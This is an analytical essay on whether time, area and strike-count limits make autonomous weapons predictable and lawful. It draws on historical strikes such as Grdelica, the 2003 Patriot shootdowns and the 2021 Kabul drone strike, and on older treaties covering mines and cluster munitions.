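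Over a long campaign, even a very low error rate produces many wrong strikes. Scharre gives the example of a weapon that tests show has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces, which most officials would consider safe. A Pentagon advisory board put the possible encounters between the Patriot air-defence system and friendly forces in the millions. With that many encounters, a 1 in 10,000 error rate could cause hundreds of friendly-fire incidents in a major war. A cap that restarts with every launch does not limit this total. Commanders would also need to count wrong strikes throughout the campaign and suspend use of the weapon if the count rose too high.

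### Swarms

The munitions in these examples do not communicate, but drones in a swarm exchange information and divide the work among themselves. In *NATO Drones*, Alex Fink and Westlake (2026) describe software that works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission while an operator confirms the target. They write that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. They help develop such systems, so the figure comes from developers of the technology. In the missions they describe, a person still decides whether to strike. When an operator must confirm every target, the operator's speed limits the number of strikes, and a swarm that no longer needed confirmation would not have that limit.

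Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy does not make up for unreliable information and can speed up its consequences. How a mistake spreads through a swarm depends on how its members reach a decision. In the Lieber Institute article, Burak Oktenli describes three arrangements:

- **Every member has to agree.** A small group strikes only if each drone's own conditions for an attack are met. If three drones must agree and each has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is 8 in a million. If they run the same software and have the same fault, it can be as high as 2%.
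- **Enough members have to get through.** Planners expect to lose some drones and send extra ones. To get ten hits with expected losses of half, they launch 20, so up to 20 may strike if the defence turns out to be weak.
- **One drone leads and the rest follow.** It is easier to establish who set the leader's instructions, but an enemy who deceives the leader deceives every drone that follows it.

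A strike cap on a swarm also requires a way to count strikes. Drones that can communicate can report each strike and stop when they reach the cap, though several may already be diving when the last report arrives. If jamming cuts contact between 100 drones with a joint cap of ten, none of them can track how many strikes the others have made. To keep to the cap, the user would have to authorize ten drones to strike before launch and send the other 90 unarmed or programmed not to fire. For single-use munitions, a cap that must hold under jamming is in practice a limit on how many armed weapons the user launches.

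Groups can also show what researchers call emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between members and is not in any one member's instructions. A flock of birds, for example, turns without a leader because each bird responds to its neighbours. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*, a study of military robotics, reports the concern that interactions within a swarm, or between opposing swarms, make unpredictable events and escalation more likely.

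Two drone boats collided during a US Navy test off California in July 2025, according to Reuters. One had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another company's boat ran into it and jumped over its deck. The accident shows how one machine's failure can affect another, though it does not demonstrate emergent behaviour.

The ICRC argues that the performance of a complex swarm can only be predicted in terms of probabilities. It doubts that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the weapon's effects, and concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. If so, they would be banned regardless of the number of strikes.

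Gunners also predict where shells will land in terms of probabilities, and artillery is lawful, so probabilities alone cannot justify this conclusion. But armies have fired enough shells to know those probabilities well, while a swarm's behaviour may depend on combinations that nobody has tested. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could affect each other, and 100 drones form 4,950, so a successful test with ten is little evidence of how a hundred will behave. A reasonable limit would be to launch no more drones together than testers have flown together in similar conditions. The ICRC's wording also begins with complex swarms but draws its conclusion about weapons based on machine learning, which leaves out drones that follow fixed rules, even though these can also produce emergent behaviour.

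The ICRC separately objects to swarms that attack people. If many weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury strike the same group of soldiers, later strikes will probably hit soldiers already wounded by earlier ones. Depending on the circumstances, this could violate the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

### Weighing several strikes together

Proportionality is harder to judge when an operation may involve many strikes. Ten states, including Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that military advantage means the advantage of the attack "as a whole", and not only of isolated parts. The United States takes a similar position in its law of war manual. This matters because a strike that looks pointless alone can be essential to a larger plan.

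The ICRC accepts a version of this for autonomous weapons, provided the strikes are related, for instance because together they are meant to destroy one military objective with several parts. In its air-defence example, where loitering munitions strike the radars, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to defeating the whole system. When strikes are unrelated, as when drones spend a day attacking any tank they find, the commander has to weigh the advantage of each one separately.

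Suppose six radars guard a valley, and aircraft can fly through safely only if all six are destroyed. One radar stands beside an apartment building. Destroying that radar alone would achieve almost nothing, so any serious risk to the residents would be excessive. The same strike may be lawful as part of an attack on all six. But the commander can't credit each of the six strikes with the full value of a safe route, because that would count one advantage six times.

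The advantage is also uncertain. If the user sends one munition per radar and each has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance of destroying all six is only 12%. In the other 88% of cases, people near the radars may die without the route becoming safe. The strength of the "as a whole" position therefore depends on how likely the whole plan is to work.

Under IHL, commanders weigh this advantage against the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". Lawyers usually take "expected" to mean reasonably foreseeable, so for the 100 munitions in the earlier example, a known 1 in 50 chance of a shared fault causing a hundred wrong strikes should count. A commander who took it to mean the mathematical average would treat shared and independent faults alike, since both average two wrong strikes. The rule does not specify how much weight to give the chance of a hundred wrong strikes, but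 a strike cap reduces the need to decide by making the worst case smaller.

A cap can also conflict with the plan. Sending two munitions to each of the six radars raises the chance of destroying them all from 12% to 57%, but on average about four of the twelve munitions will arrive after their radar has been destroyed. A radio receiver like the Harpy's cannot distinguish a destroyed radar from one that its crew has switched off. Unless someone recalls the spare munitions or their active period ends, they will keep circling, ready to strike the next transmitter that matches the profile.

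## Do short missions and small areas keep conditions stable?

Three things can make a place change more after activation than the commander expects, even with a ten-minute active period and a permitted area of one square kilometre.

Conditions can change during the mission, as when a school lets out or soldiers leave a truck they had borrowed. The site can also differ from the conditions in which engineers tested the weapon, for example if they tested its camera in a dry desert and the army uses it in a wet market town. This difference exists from the start of the mission, even if nothing at the site changes. Finally, the attack itself can change conditions, as people run, smoke covers the road and ambulances arrive.

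The limits affect each of these differently.

| Source of unpredictability | Shorter active period | Smaller permitted area | Strike cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change during the mission | Leaves less time for changes | Usually contains fewer people and vehicles | Limits the damage, not the chance of a change |
| Mismatch between the site and the tests | Fewer objects to misidentify, but the same error rate for each | Fewer objects to misidentify, but the same error rate for each | Limits the number of wrong strikes |
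| Reactions to the attack | Helps only if the period ends before people react | Helps little, because people arrive from outside | Helps if the weapon stops after one strike and someone looks again |

The change-rate model for limits on duration describes only the first of these sources, where the risk falls towards zero as the active period gets shorter. Shortening the period doesn't reduce a mismatch in this way, and reactions may not begin until the first strike.

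### What the ICRC claimed in 2019

The ICRC itself has made only modest claims for the limits. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), submitted to the CCW expert group as working paper WP.7, draws on a June 2018 meeting with independent experts. In it, the ICRC argues that all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable because their environment triggers them, and that constraints on the task, timeframe, area and environment might mitigate this "to some extent". Machine learning adds a risk of unpredictability that comes from the software, and the ICRC wrote in 2021 that this problem exists whatever the weapon's surroundings.

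WP.7 distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Predictability can mean knowing the process by which a system works or knowing the outcome. The person who lays a landmine knows that enough pressure will set it off but doesn't know who will step on it. Limits on time and area narrow the range of outcomes, but they don't make an opaque process, such as that of image-recognition software, any easier to understand.

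Opacity does most harm when software is used in conditions that its track record doesn't cover. A commander could reasonably rely on software that nobody can explain if it had told lorries from rocket launchers thousands of times in the same kind of place. At an unfamiliar site, the commander would have no such record and would want to reason from how the software works, which is often impossible with machine learning.

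### A mismatch from the first second

A new site can disrupt several parts of a weapon's performance. In its paper on IHL, the ICRC lists the main ones: whether the target profile describes only military objectives, how accurately the sensor detects what the profile requires, how reliably the software and other components trigger a strike, and how accurately the strike lands. The ICRC compares the user to someone firing a laser-guided bomb, who has to know how the guidance works to judge how a smoke screen will affect it.

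Image recognition often works less well in places, weather or seasons that its training pictures did not cover. WP.7 adds that such software has no understanding of meaning or context and makes mistakes that a person never would. A soldier who sees long tubes on the back of a lorry may notice that they are drainpipes and that the lorry is turning into a building site. Software that compares shapes cannot take the building site into account unless its makers included such clues.

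The wrong-trigger formula shows how much a mismatch can matter. In the earlier example, 100 square kilometres of open country contain five civilian lorries at the start, and ten more arrive every hour. Suppose the weapon mistook 1% of such lorries for targets in tests but mistakes 10% at this site, because local lorries often carry pipes. Both rates are invented.

| Chance of mistaking a lorry for a target | Wrong triggers expected in 10 minutes | Wrong triggers expected in 6 hours |
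|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the tests | 0.07 (a 6% chance of at least one) | 0.65 (48%) |
| 10%, at this site | 0.67 (49%) | 6.5 (almost 100%) |

Ten minutes with the mismatched sensor are about as dangerous as six hours with a sensor that works as tested. The short mission still cuts the expected number of wrong triggers by nine-tenths in either case. But a commander who trusts the tests will believe the risk is 6% when it is 49%, and shortening the mission won't correct that belief.

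Weapons of the same type will share any mismatch with the conditions they meet, so sending many of them on short missions brings back much of the danger. In this case, a limit on the total number of strikes by the whole group is a better safeguard than a shorter time limit.

An enemy can also create any of these conditions on purpose. Decoys placed before activation produce a mismatch, moving equipment into a schoolyard produces a change, and switching on a captured or spare transmitter after the first explosion exploits the reaction. The ICRC concludes that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in war than similar machines in peacetime. Short missions give an enemy less time to respond to a weapon already in the air, but they don't undo preparations already made. A small area can reduce the number of decoys an enemy needs. At five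 decoys per square kilometre, covering 100 square kilometres takes 500 decoys, but an enemy who can guess which square kilometre the attacker will choose needs only five.

### The Grdelica train, 1999

Some of the most precisely timed evidence on how quickly a judgement can fail comes from attacks in which people chose the targets or supervised the weapon. Although these cases cannot give an error rate for autonomous weapons, they can show how fast a scene changes and how much people miss, which matters to anyone who has to judge a place before activating a weapon.

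On 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO believed the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The first bomb hit a passenger train that was crossing and cut one of its five coaches in half. The crew then launched a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. The attack killed at least ten people and injured at least 15.

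General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said that the pilot saw movement on the screen with "less than a second" to go, too late to divert the first bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied the cockpit video, argued that events had unfolded more slowly than the footage suggested, leaving considerably more time to react. A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It concluded that even on Wenz's estimate, the person controlling the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds. It also found that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the crew had not hit the train deliberately.

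Wenz put the length of the bridge at 50 metres. At an assumed speed of 70 kilometres an hour, a train travels 136 metres in seven seconds, so one could have reached an empty bridge while the bomb was on its way. Few rules on autonomous weapons would limit use to seven seconds or to an area the size of a bridge, and even limits that tight would not have kept conditions on this bridge stable. A railway timetable would have been more useful than a shorter flight, because it would have shown when the bridge was likely to be empty.

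The second bomb shows how an attack can change its own surroundings. By Clark's account, the first impact had pushed the train forward, moving parts of it, with civilians aboard, across the bridge towards the new aim point. Smoke from the explosion and cloud also covered the bridge, so the crew could not make out on camera what was there.

A person made a new decision between the two bombs, as a strike cap of one would require. That decision was no safeguard because the person did not have a clear view of the bridge. A cap protects against reactions to the first strike only if the user has to wait for the smoke to clear and look again before the next one. The committee was divided on whether the second attack involved recklessness but agreed that the prosecutor should not open an investigation.

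None of this shows that software would have done worse than the crew. Clark said that the pilot was concentrating on the aim point on a screen about five inches across. A program checking the whole image might have detected the train earlier, but this would have helped only if its designers had programmed it to stop the attack when it detected a train, and if the bomb could still be steered away.

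### A longer attack, two days later

On 14 April NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, apparently killing 70 to 75 people and injuring about 100. Many were refugees. NATO said the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the pilots, who were about five kilometres up and relied on the naked eye. The committee found the precise facts hard to establish, but by its account an aircraft bombed the lead vehicle of one convoy at about 11:10, and others dropped more bombs from 11:48 until about 12:45. Someone raised doubts at around 12:40, and an order at around 13:00 suspended the attacks until the target could be verified.

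A time limit that required the pilots to get new permission one hour after the first bomb, with a proper check of the target, would have prevented the bombing from 12:19 onwards. It would not have prevented the earlier strikes, because the crews had already misidentified vehicles when those strikes began.

According to the Yugoslav government, people fled from the convoy into nearby houses after the first bombs, and aircraft then hit the houses. If that is accurate, the attack drove civilians into buildings that looked no different from before. Even a careful survey of the area at 11:00 would soon have been wrong about who was in those houses.

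### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and its operators fired in self-defence.

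The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Nothing changed in the surroundings during that minute that turned a lawful target into an unlawful one. The fault lay in the computer's settings, which did not suit the war. Its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. The inquiry found that they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Other failures contributed. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, probably had no power. The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode, and its main communications equipment was still on the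 way from the United States, so the crew had only a partial picture of the traffic around them.

A Patriot missile later destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who examined both incidents, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that phase of the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and the operators' training did not cover it.

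The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found another mismatch between how Patriot operated and the conditions it met in Iraq. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 flights per missile.

Those numbers help explain how a rare error could make up such a large share of the engagements. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,500. At that rate, Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft in about one in 200 of the battles its designers had in mind, with 100 enemy missiles and 100 friendly aircraft in the air. The comparison is rough because some flights passed several batteries and others passed none, but it shows that a weapon with the same software can have an acceptable record in one setting and an unacceptable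 one in another.

Patriot is closer to an autonomous weapon than the bombs used at Grdelica. An essay published by CNAS (2017) counts it among the first American tactical systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat, and describes an automatic and a semi-automatic mode. But the British inquiry attributes the launch against the Tornado to the crew, so this was a failure of supervised automation. The crew had been trained to accept the computer's classification, and an autonomous weapon has no crew to question its classifications. The incident is therefore directly relevant to mismatch, but provides little evidence about how long a weapon should be allowed to search.

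It also shows that less time is not always safer. Limiting how long a weapon is active restricts the weapon, but its supervisors are the ones restricted when they must decide quickly. If the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew might have died while waiting, so a rule simply requiring them to delay would not have been workable. Tighter criteria would have reduced the danger without requiring more time.

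### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and many Afghans, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. According to a timeline from U.S. Central Command (2021), the surveillance team had up to six drones available that morning and first saw the car at 8:52 a.m., at a compound it associated with the Islamic State's Afghan branch. The team followed the car for about eight hours. The car backed into a courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit it at 4:53.

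The team reported two men at the scene, but the missile killed three men and seven children, all civilians. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found that the car had posed no danger to American forces and that the team had been wrong about who was in the target area. According to CBS News, the investigation found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound whom nobody noticed at the time.

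The team had watched the car all day but had seen it in this courtyard for only two minutes, so they knew much more about the car's movements than about the people who lived there. Someone who follows a target may have hours of recent footage and still know almost nothing about the place where the strike will occur. Surveying the permitted area addresses that problem better than watching one object does.

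The mistake about the car began earlier. The team had intelligence that attackers would use a white Corolla, and it interpreted what it saw during the day as confirmation. The Inspector General blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, along with execution errors and communication breakdowns. Throughout the day, the team would have met a rule requiring recent information, but further observation made it more confident in a false conclusion.

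This kind of error can occur even when the target is a building and nothing moves. On 7 May 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because an intelligence officer had worked out the wrong location for the intended target, a Yugoslav procurement agency. None of the three maps he used showed the embassy in its actual location, and later checks did not reveal the mistake. The strike was aimed at a single address, and a faster missile would have hit the same building.

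The Kabul strike is a reason not to assume that an hour or a day of good video leaves the user well informed. People made the decisions, so it is not evidence that software would have chosen the Corolla or failed to notice the child. The team concentrated several drones on one car, whereas a person who activates an autonomous weapon over a square kilometre may have to judge dozens of vehicles and courtyards, with less time for each.

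### Why small and short can still be safer

A user can inspect all of a small area just before activation, whereas the first pictures of a large one are out of date before the survey ends. This is a stronger defence of the limits than the claim that small places are naturally calm. The Kabul team's failure partly supports this defence, because a deliberate search of the courtyard might have found the child the team overlooked while concentrating on the car.

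Small areas also make it practical to look for a mismatch. Suppose a square kilometre of town contains 20 civilian lorries. Before activation, a reconnaissance drone photographs them with the same kind of camera as the weapon's, and technicians run the weapon's software on the pictures. If the software mistakes one lorry in ten for a target, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among the 20 is

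1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 88%

The user would then probably discover the problem before launching anything. The same test across 100 square kilometres would take much longer, and many of the lorries would have moved before it was complete.

Testing the software on 20 lorries can reveal a high error rate, but a perfect score doesn't prove that the rate is low. Software that mistakes 14% of lorries for targets would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the technicians would need to test it on about 300 lorries without a mistake. A square kilometre doesn't contain that many, so the user still depends on tests done elsewhere.

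Another advantage is that people can check the settings. An officer can read the finishing time, the coordinates and the strike cap before launch, and an investigator can compare them with the weapon's log afterwards. It is far harder to establish whether a place was stable. At Grdelica, estimates of the time available ranged from less than one second to seven or eight seconds, even though there was a video of the attack. The Air Force Inspector General interviewed 29 people to reconstruct the Kabul strike.

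However, checking that people followed the settings does not show that the settings were right. In Kuwait, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with their rules for self-defence, and the Tornado had followed the published speed and height for its return. A log can show that a user obeyed a ten-minute limit, but someone still has to justify the choice of ten minutes.

Defenders can also point out that armed forces already restrict how they use most autonomous weapons. WP.7 finds a similar approach in civilian industry, where standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars combine operational constraints, such as limits on where and when the machines operate, with human supervision and reliability requirements.

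We cannot tell from this record how much of the safety comes from limits on duration and area, because the same weapons usually also have narrow target profiles, empty surroundings and supervisors, any of which might explain the good results. The high seas, for example, are mostly empty with or without a time limit. Patriot was also used under restrictions, as a supervised, defensive weapon intended mainly for missiles, but it still shot down two friendly aircraft. It also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged its missile defence a substantial success. A weapon restricted in this way can therefore be useful and still be unsafe in unfamiliar traffic.

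### Why the chosen square kilometre may be the worst one

Commanders choose small areas where they expect to find the enemy, often because fighting is already under way there. Soldiers are moving, civilians are fleeing or hiding, and people are using vehicles in unusual ways. A rate measured across a whole district can therefore be badly wrong for the area the commander chooses.

Take a district of 100 square kilometres, again with invented figures. In 95 of them, something relevant changes about once every 100 hours. In the other five, where the two sides are fighting, something changes every 20 minutes, or three times an hour. The average rate for one square kilometre is

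(95 × 0.01 + 5 × 3) / 100 = 0.16 changes per hour

A planner who uses this average for a ten-minute mission in one square kilometre expects a 2.6% chance of a change. In a contested square kilometre, the real chance is 39%, fifteen times as high. Choosing the smaller area has concentrated the weapon in contested ground, where the average is least accurate.

Conditions can also change during a short mission. A commander may choose a ten-minute window because a convoy is due to arrive or an assault is about to start, which is when conditions are most likely to change. The commander would learn little about those ten minutes from observing the area for a day beforehand while it was quiet.

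The average can also hide a mismatch. If engineers test a sensor across a large region, most of their pictures may show farmland and undamaged roads, while a contested town in that region contains burnt-out lorries, smoke, rubble and vehicles under tarpaulins. The error rate could be 1% for the region but much higher in the town. Patriot's broad missile criteria had a similar problem because they reflected threats from around the world rather than those in Iraq.

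A defender of the limits can reply that the comparison is unfair, because the alternative to a small contested area is often a large area that includes the same fighting. A drone allowed to search the whole district could strike in all five contested square kilometres and in the other 95. If the objective requires an attack in the town, confining the weapon to one square kilometre of it still exposes fewer people than letting it search the whole district. Fighting may also have driven civilians away, leaving some contested ground with fewer look-alikes than the villages behind the lines.

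This reply is right about exposure, but it doesn't show that conditions stay stable. A smaller area can reduce the number of people at risk while leaving those inside it in greater danger than the commander believes. This matters most if the commander uses the short mission and small area to justify a target profile, or a lack of supervision, that would be unacceptable over a wider region.

The better reply is that users can measure the place itself, treating regional averages only as a starting point. With current pictures of the square kilometre, a user can estimate its traffic, run the software on the vehicles shown and choose a finishing time based on what is happening that day. Opponents answer that users are least able to do this where they most want autonomous weapons. The jamming that prevents an operator from controlling the weapon may also stop a reconnaissance drone from sending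 pictures, and air defences may shoot the drone down. The user would then know the size of the area and the length of the mission, but have little basis for estimating how often the judgement made at activation will turn out wrong.

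## Time, area and number limits in older weapons treaties

The ICRC calls mines and booby traps "rudimentary autonomous weapons". Anyone who lays a mine knows where it is and roughly how long it will work, but not who or what will set it off. States have been setting treaty limits on such weapons since 1907.

| Treaty | Time | Area | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907), on naval mines | Drifting contact mines must become harmless within one hour of the loss of control | No maximum; states must announce danger zones they no longer watch | No limit |
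| Amended Protocol II to the CCW (1996), on landmines | At most 10% of mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days | No maximum; anti-personnel mines that miss the time standard must lie in a marked, protected and monitored area | No limit |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Exempt weapons need self-destruction and self-deactivation devices, with no set period | No maximum | Exempt weapons have fewer than ten submunitions, each over 4 kg and each for a single target |

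### One hour at sea

In 1907, naval mines exploded when a ship's hull touched them. Some floated freely, and others were anchored by a cable. Hague Convention VIII requires a floating mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it misses its target.

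The one-hour limit also limits the area in which a floating mine can do harm. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts about 3.7 kilometres before it becomes harmless.

The Hague time limit starts when control ends, whereas the active period of an autonomous weapon starts at activation. A limit of the Hague type would suit a loitering munition that relies on an operator to recall it. The munition could search for hours under supervision, but could operate for only a fixed time after jamming cut the link.

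The treaty is much looser on anchored mines, which navies mostly relied on. States promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". A state that lacks suitable mines must convert its stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The treaty also forbids mining an enemy's coast if the sole object is to intercept commercial shipping, so a commander can avoid the ban by naming a second object. These rules apply in a war only if every country fighting in it has joined the treaty.

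According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study of the treaty, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. It covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship's magnetism or noise. The study concludes that the treaty still influenced customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. New sensors are less likely to make the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon obsolete, because that definition depends on whether a person chooses the target.

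### Thirty days, then 120

Landmines can remain dangerous for decades. States soon found the CCW's first landmine protocol (1980) inadequate and replaced it with a stricter version, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II.

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets time limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. Each mine must have a self-destruction mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature. No more than 10% of mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The back-up makes a mine inoperable by irreversibly using up a part it needs, such as its battery. After 120 days, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work.

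For 10,000 mines, the standard allows up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to ten to still work after 120. If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable at least 99% of them. A mine with a dead battery meets the 120-day rule, but it still contains explosive and someone has to dispose of it.

These are standards for how manufacturers design and build mines. The protocol doesn't provide for inspectors, or for anyone to count the failures after a battle. States could also postpone meeting the requirements for existing mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

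The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines contains no figures. These mines need similar devices only "to the extent feasible", and must stop working when they no longer serve their military purpose. Anti-vehicle mines laid by hand need no timer. When diplomats tried to negotiate further rules on anti-vehicle mines in 2006, a paper published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed "active life" among the most controversial issues. The talks did not produce a new protocol.

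The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects but not people. The closest older weapon is therefore the anti-vehicle mine, which is an awkward precedent because states never agreed on how many days it could stay active. For autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise, the ICRC's proposal closely follows the anti-vehicle rule. It drops the words about feasibility, but the end of the active period still depends on the weapon's "military purpose", which the user can interpret generously.

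### A fence in place of a clock

An army may use hand-laid anti-personnel mines without the two devices if it keeps civilians out. It must make the perimeter markings visible to anyone about to enter, protect the area with a fence or other means, and have soldiers monitor it. Before leaving, it must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept the same duties. The protocol requires the signs to be red or orange with a reflecting yellow border, and triangular signs must be at least 28 by 20 centimetres.

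The protocol does not set a maximum size for a minefield. Under its rules, time and area limits partly substitute for each other, so a mine needs a timer unless it is fenced. The 2020 SIPRI report on autonomous weapons recommended the same kind of trade-off between controls.

One exception more closely resembles a limit on autonomous weapons. Soldiers may use mines that throw fragments in one direction, such as the American Claymore, for up to 72 hours without a fence or signs. The mines must be right beside the unit that placed them, and someone must still monitor the area to keep civilians out.

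An army no longer has to fence, monitor and clear a minefield if enemy action forces it out of the area. The new occupier then has to maintain the protections around the minefield as far as feasible, but may not know where it is. The protocol therefore requires armies to record the location of each minefield. For scattered mines, they must also record the number, type and self-destruction time.

US practice in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before these rules, shows the danger of poor records. The US General Accounting Office's *Military Operations* (2002) cites an Army report that the Air Force flew more than 35 missions to drop Gator mines without recording them. Army units later found themselves moving through Gator minefields they had not known about. A geofence avoids part of this problem because the weapon stores its own boundary, but other units don't know where that boundary is unless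 someone tells them.

### Counting submunitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that releases smaller explosives over an area. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, in the text published by the United Nations, covers submunitions of less than 20 kilograms and does not apply to mines. It bans these weapons but exempts munitions that meet five conditions:

- The munition contains fewer than ten submunitions.
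- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exemption suits sensor-fuzed shells such as BONUS, which carries two submunitions. The stated aim is to avoid both indiscriminate area effects and unexploded submunitions. The ICRC cites a legal commentary that takes "target object" to mean that the exemption concerns weapons used against vehicles and equipment, not people.

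The American M26 rocket carried 644 M77 submunitions, so a full launcher load of 12 rockets scattered 7,728. Twelve munitions that met the exemption could release at most 108. But the limit applies to each munition, and an army may fire as many munitions as it likes. A strike cap that applies to each drone but not to the group has the same weakness.

A weapon must also meet all five conditions together. Nine small bomblets without sensors would meet the limit on number but still explode wherever they landed. The treaty therefore supports a strike cap only in combination with limits on what the weapon can attack and how long it stays dangerous. It sets no maximum failure rate for the self-destruction device.

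### Promised and measured reliability

American self-destructing mines have a timer with settings of 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days. According to the Army's manual, a mine blows itself up after 80 to 100% of the set time, so a four-hour mine may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. This built-in limit is conservative, and bomb-disposal teams add their own margin by waiting 22 days before approaching Gator mines, about one and a half times the longest setting.

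The Pentagon told the GAO that self-destruction worked in 99.99% of mines, and the battery back-up in more than 99.999%. Its project office had tested almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, and none stayed live. This is strong evidence that the mines are reliable under proving-ground conditions, because if even 1 in 22,000 stayed live, 67,000 tests would include at least one failure about 95% of the time.

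In the Gulf War, American forces reported using 117,634 such mines. At the promised rate, about 12 should have failed. Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, and the company reported finding 1,977 of the mines there.

The figure is questionable because CMS reported 746 dud RAAM anti-tank mines, although the Marines said they had fired only 432. Either CMS misidentified some of them or American forces used more than they recorded. The Department of Defense objected that the GAO's report rested on assertions and speculation, but the GAO said the department offered no alternative data. A Pentagon project manager who had visited the clearance operation in 1992 thought its records were thorough and accurate.

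The figures for air-dropped Gator mines do not have this inconsistency. CMS found 1,046 Gators, or 0.9% of the 116,770 that American forces reported dropping. That is 90 times the promised rate, and the count excludes any mines in the other six sectors or in Iraq. The share is 3% for anti-personnel Gators. The Pentagon's documents also contradict its promise, as do its figures for ordinary submunitions, most of which had no self-destruction device.

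| Weapon | Promised or expected failure rate | Other official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterable mines in general | 0.01% | 2 to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended (Army manual) |
| RAAM anti-tank mine | 0.01% | Over 7% with a short timer, over 10% with a long one (Army study, 2000) |
| Volcano mine system | 0.01% | 66 of 564 failed a test, of which one was a hazardous dud |
| Submunitions in general | 2 to 4% | 8% (Army estimate); 40% in one area (disposal teams' estimate) |
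| M77 rocket submunition | 5% (Army goal) | 10 to 20% in the Gulf War |

The figures do not all measure the same thing. In the Volcano test, most failures left no live mine behind, and 24 of the mines had never armed. A dud submunition is one that did not explode on landing.

Differences between test and battlefield conditions probably explain much of the gap. Army manuals warn that mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. GAO's earlier report *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) describes a test in which rocket submunitions had a 23% dud rate after cooling to −25°F (−32°C). The Army had not repeated the test at temperatures like those in the Gulf.

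Even a failure rate of 3% would have satisfied the 30-day rule that states adopted in 1996, which allows 10%. It is harder to tell whether the mines would have met the 120-day rule, which allows one in 1,000 to still work. That would be about 28 of the anti-personnel Gators. CMS found 841, but their batteries may have been dead by then. CMS staff treated them as dangerous anyway, and some staff believed that Gators had exploded by themselves more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

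Pentagon records attribute no American casualties to American mines, although the cause of many explosions is unknown. Unexploded cluster submunitions killed or injured 80 American service members. Timers and batteries therefore probably made mines much safer, though not as safe as promised. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch that many officers had privately said they would never use scatterable mines where their own troops had to operate.

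### From limits to a ban

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC explains that an overwhelming majority of states considered the 1996 restrictions insufficient.

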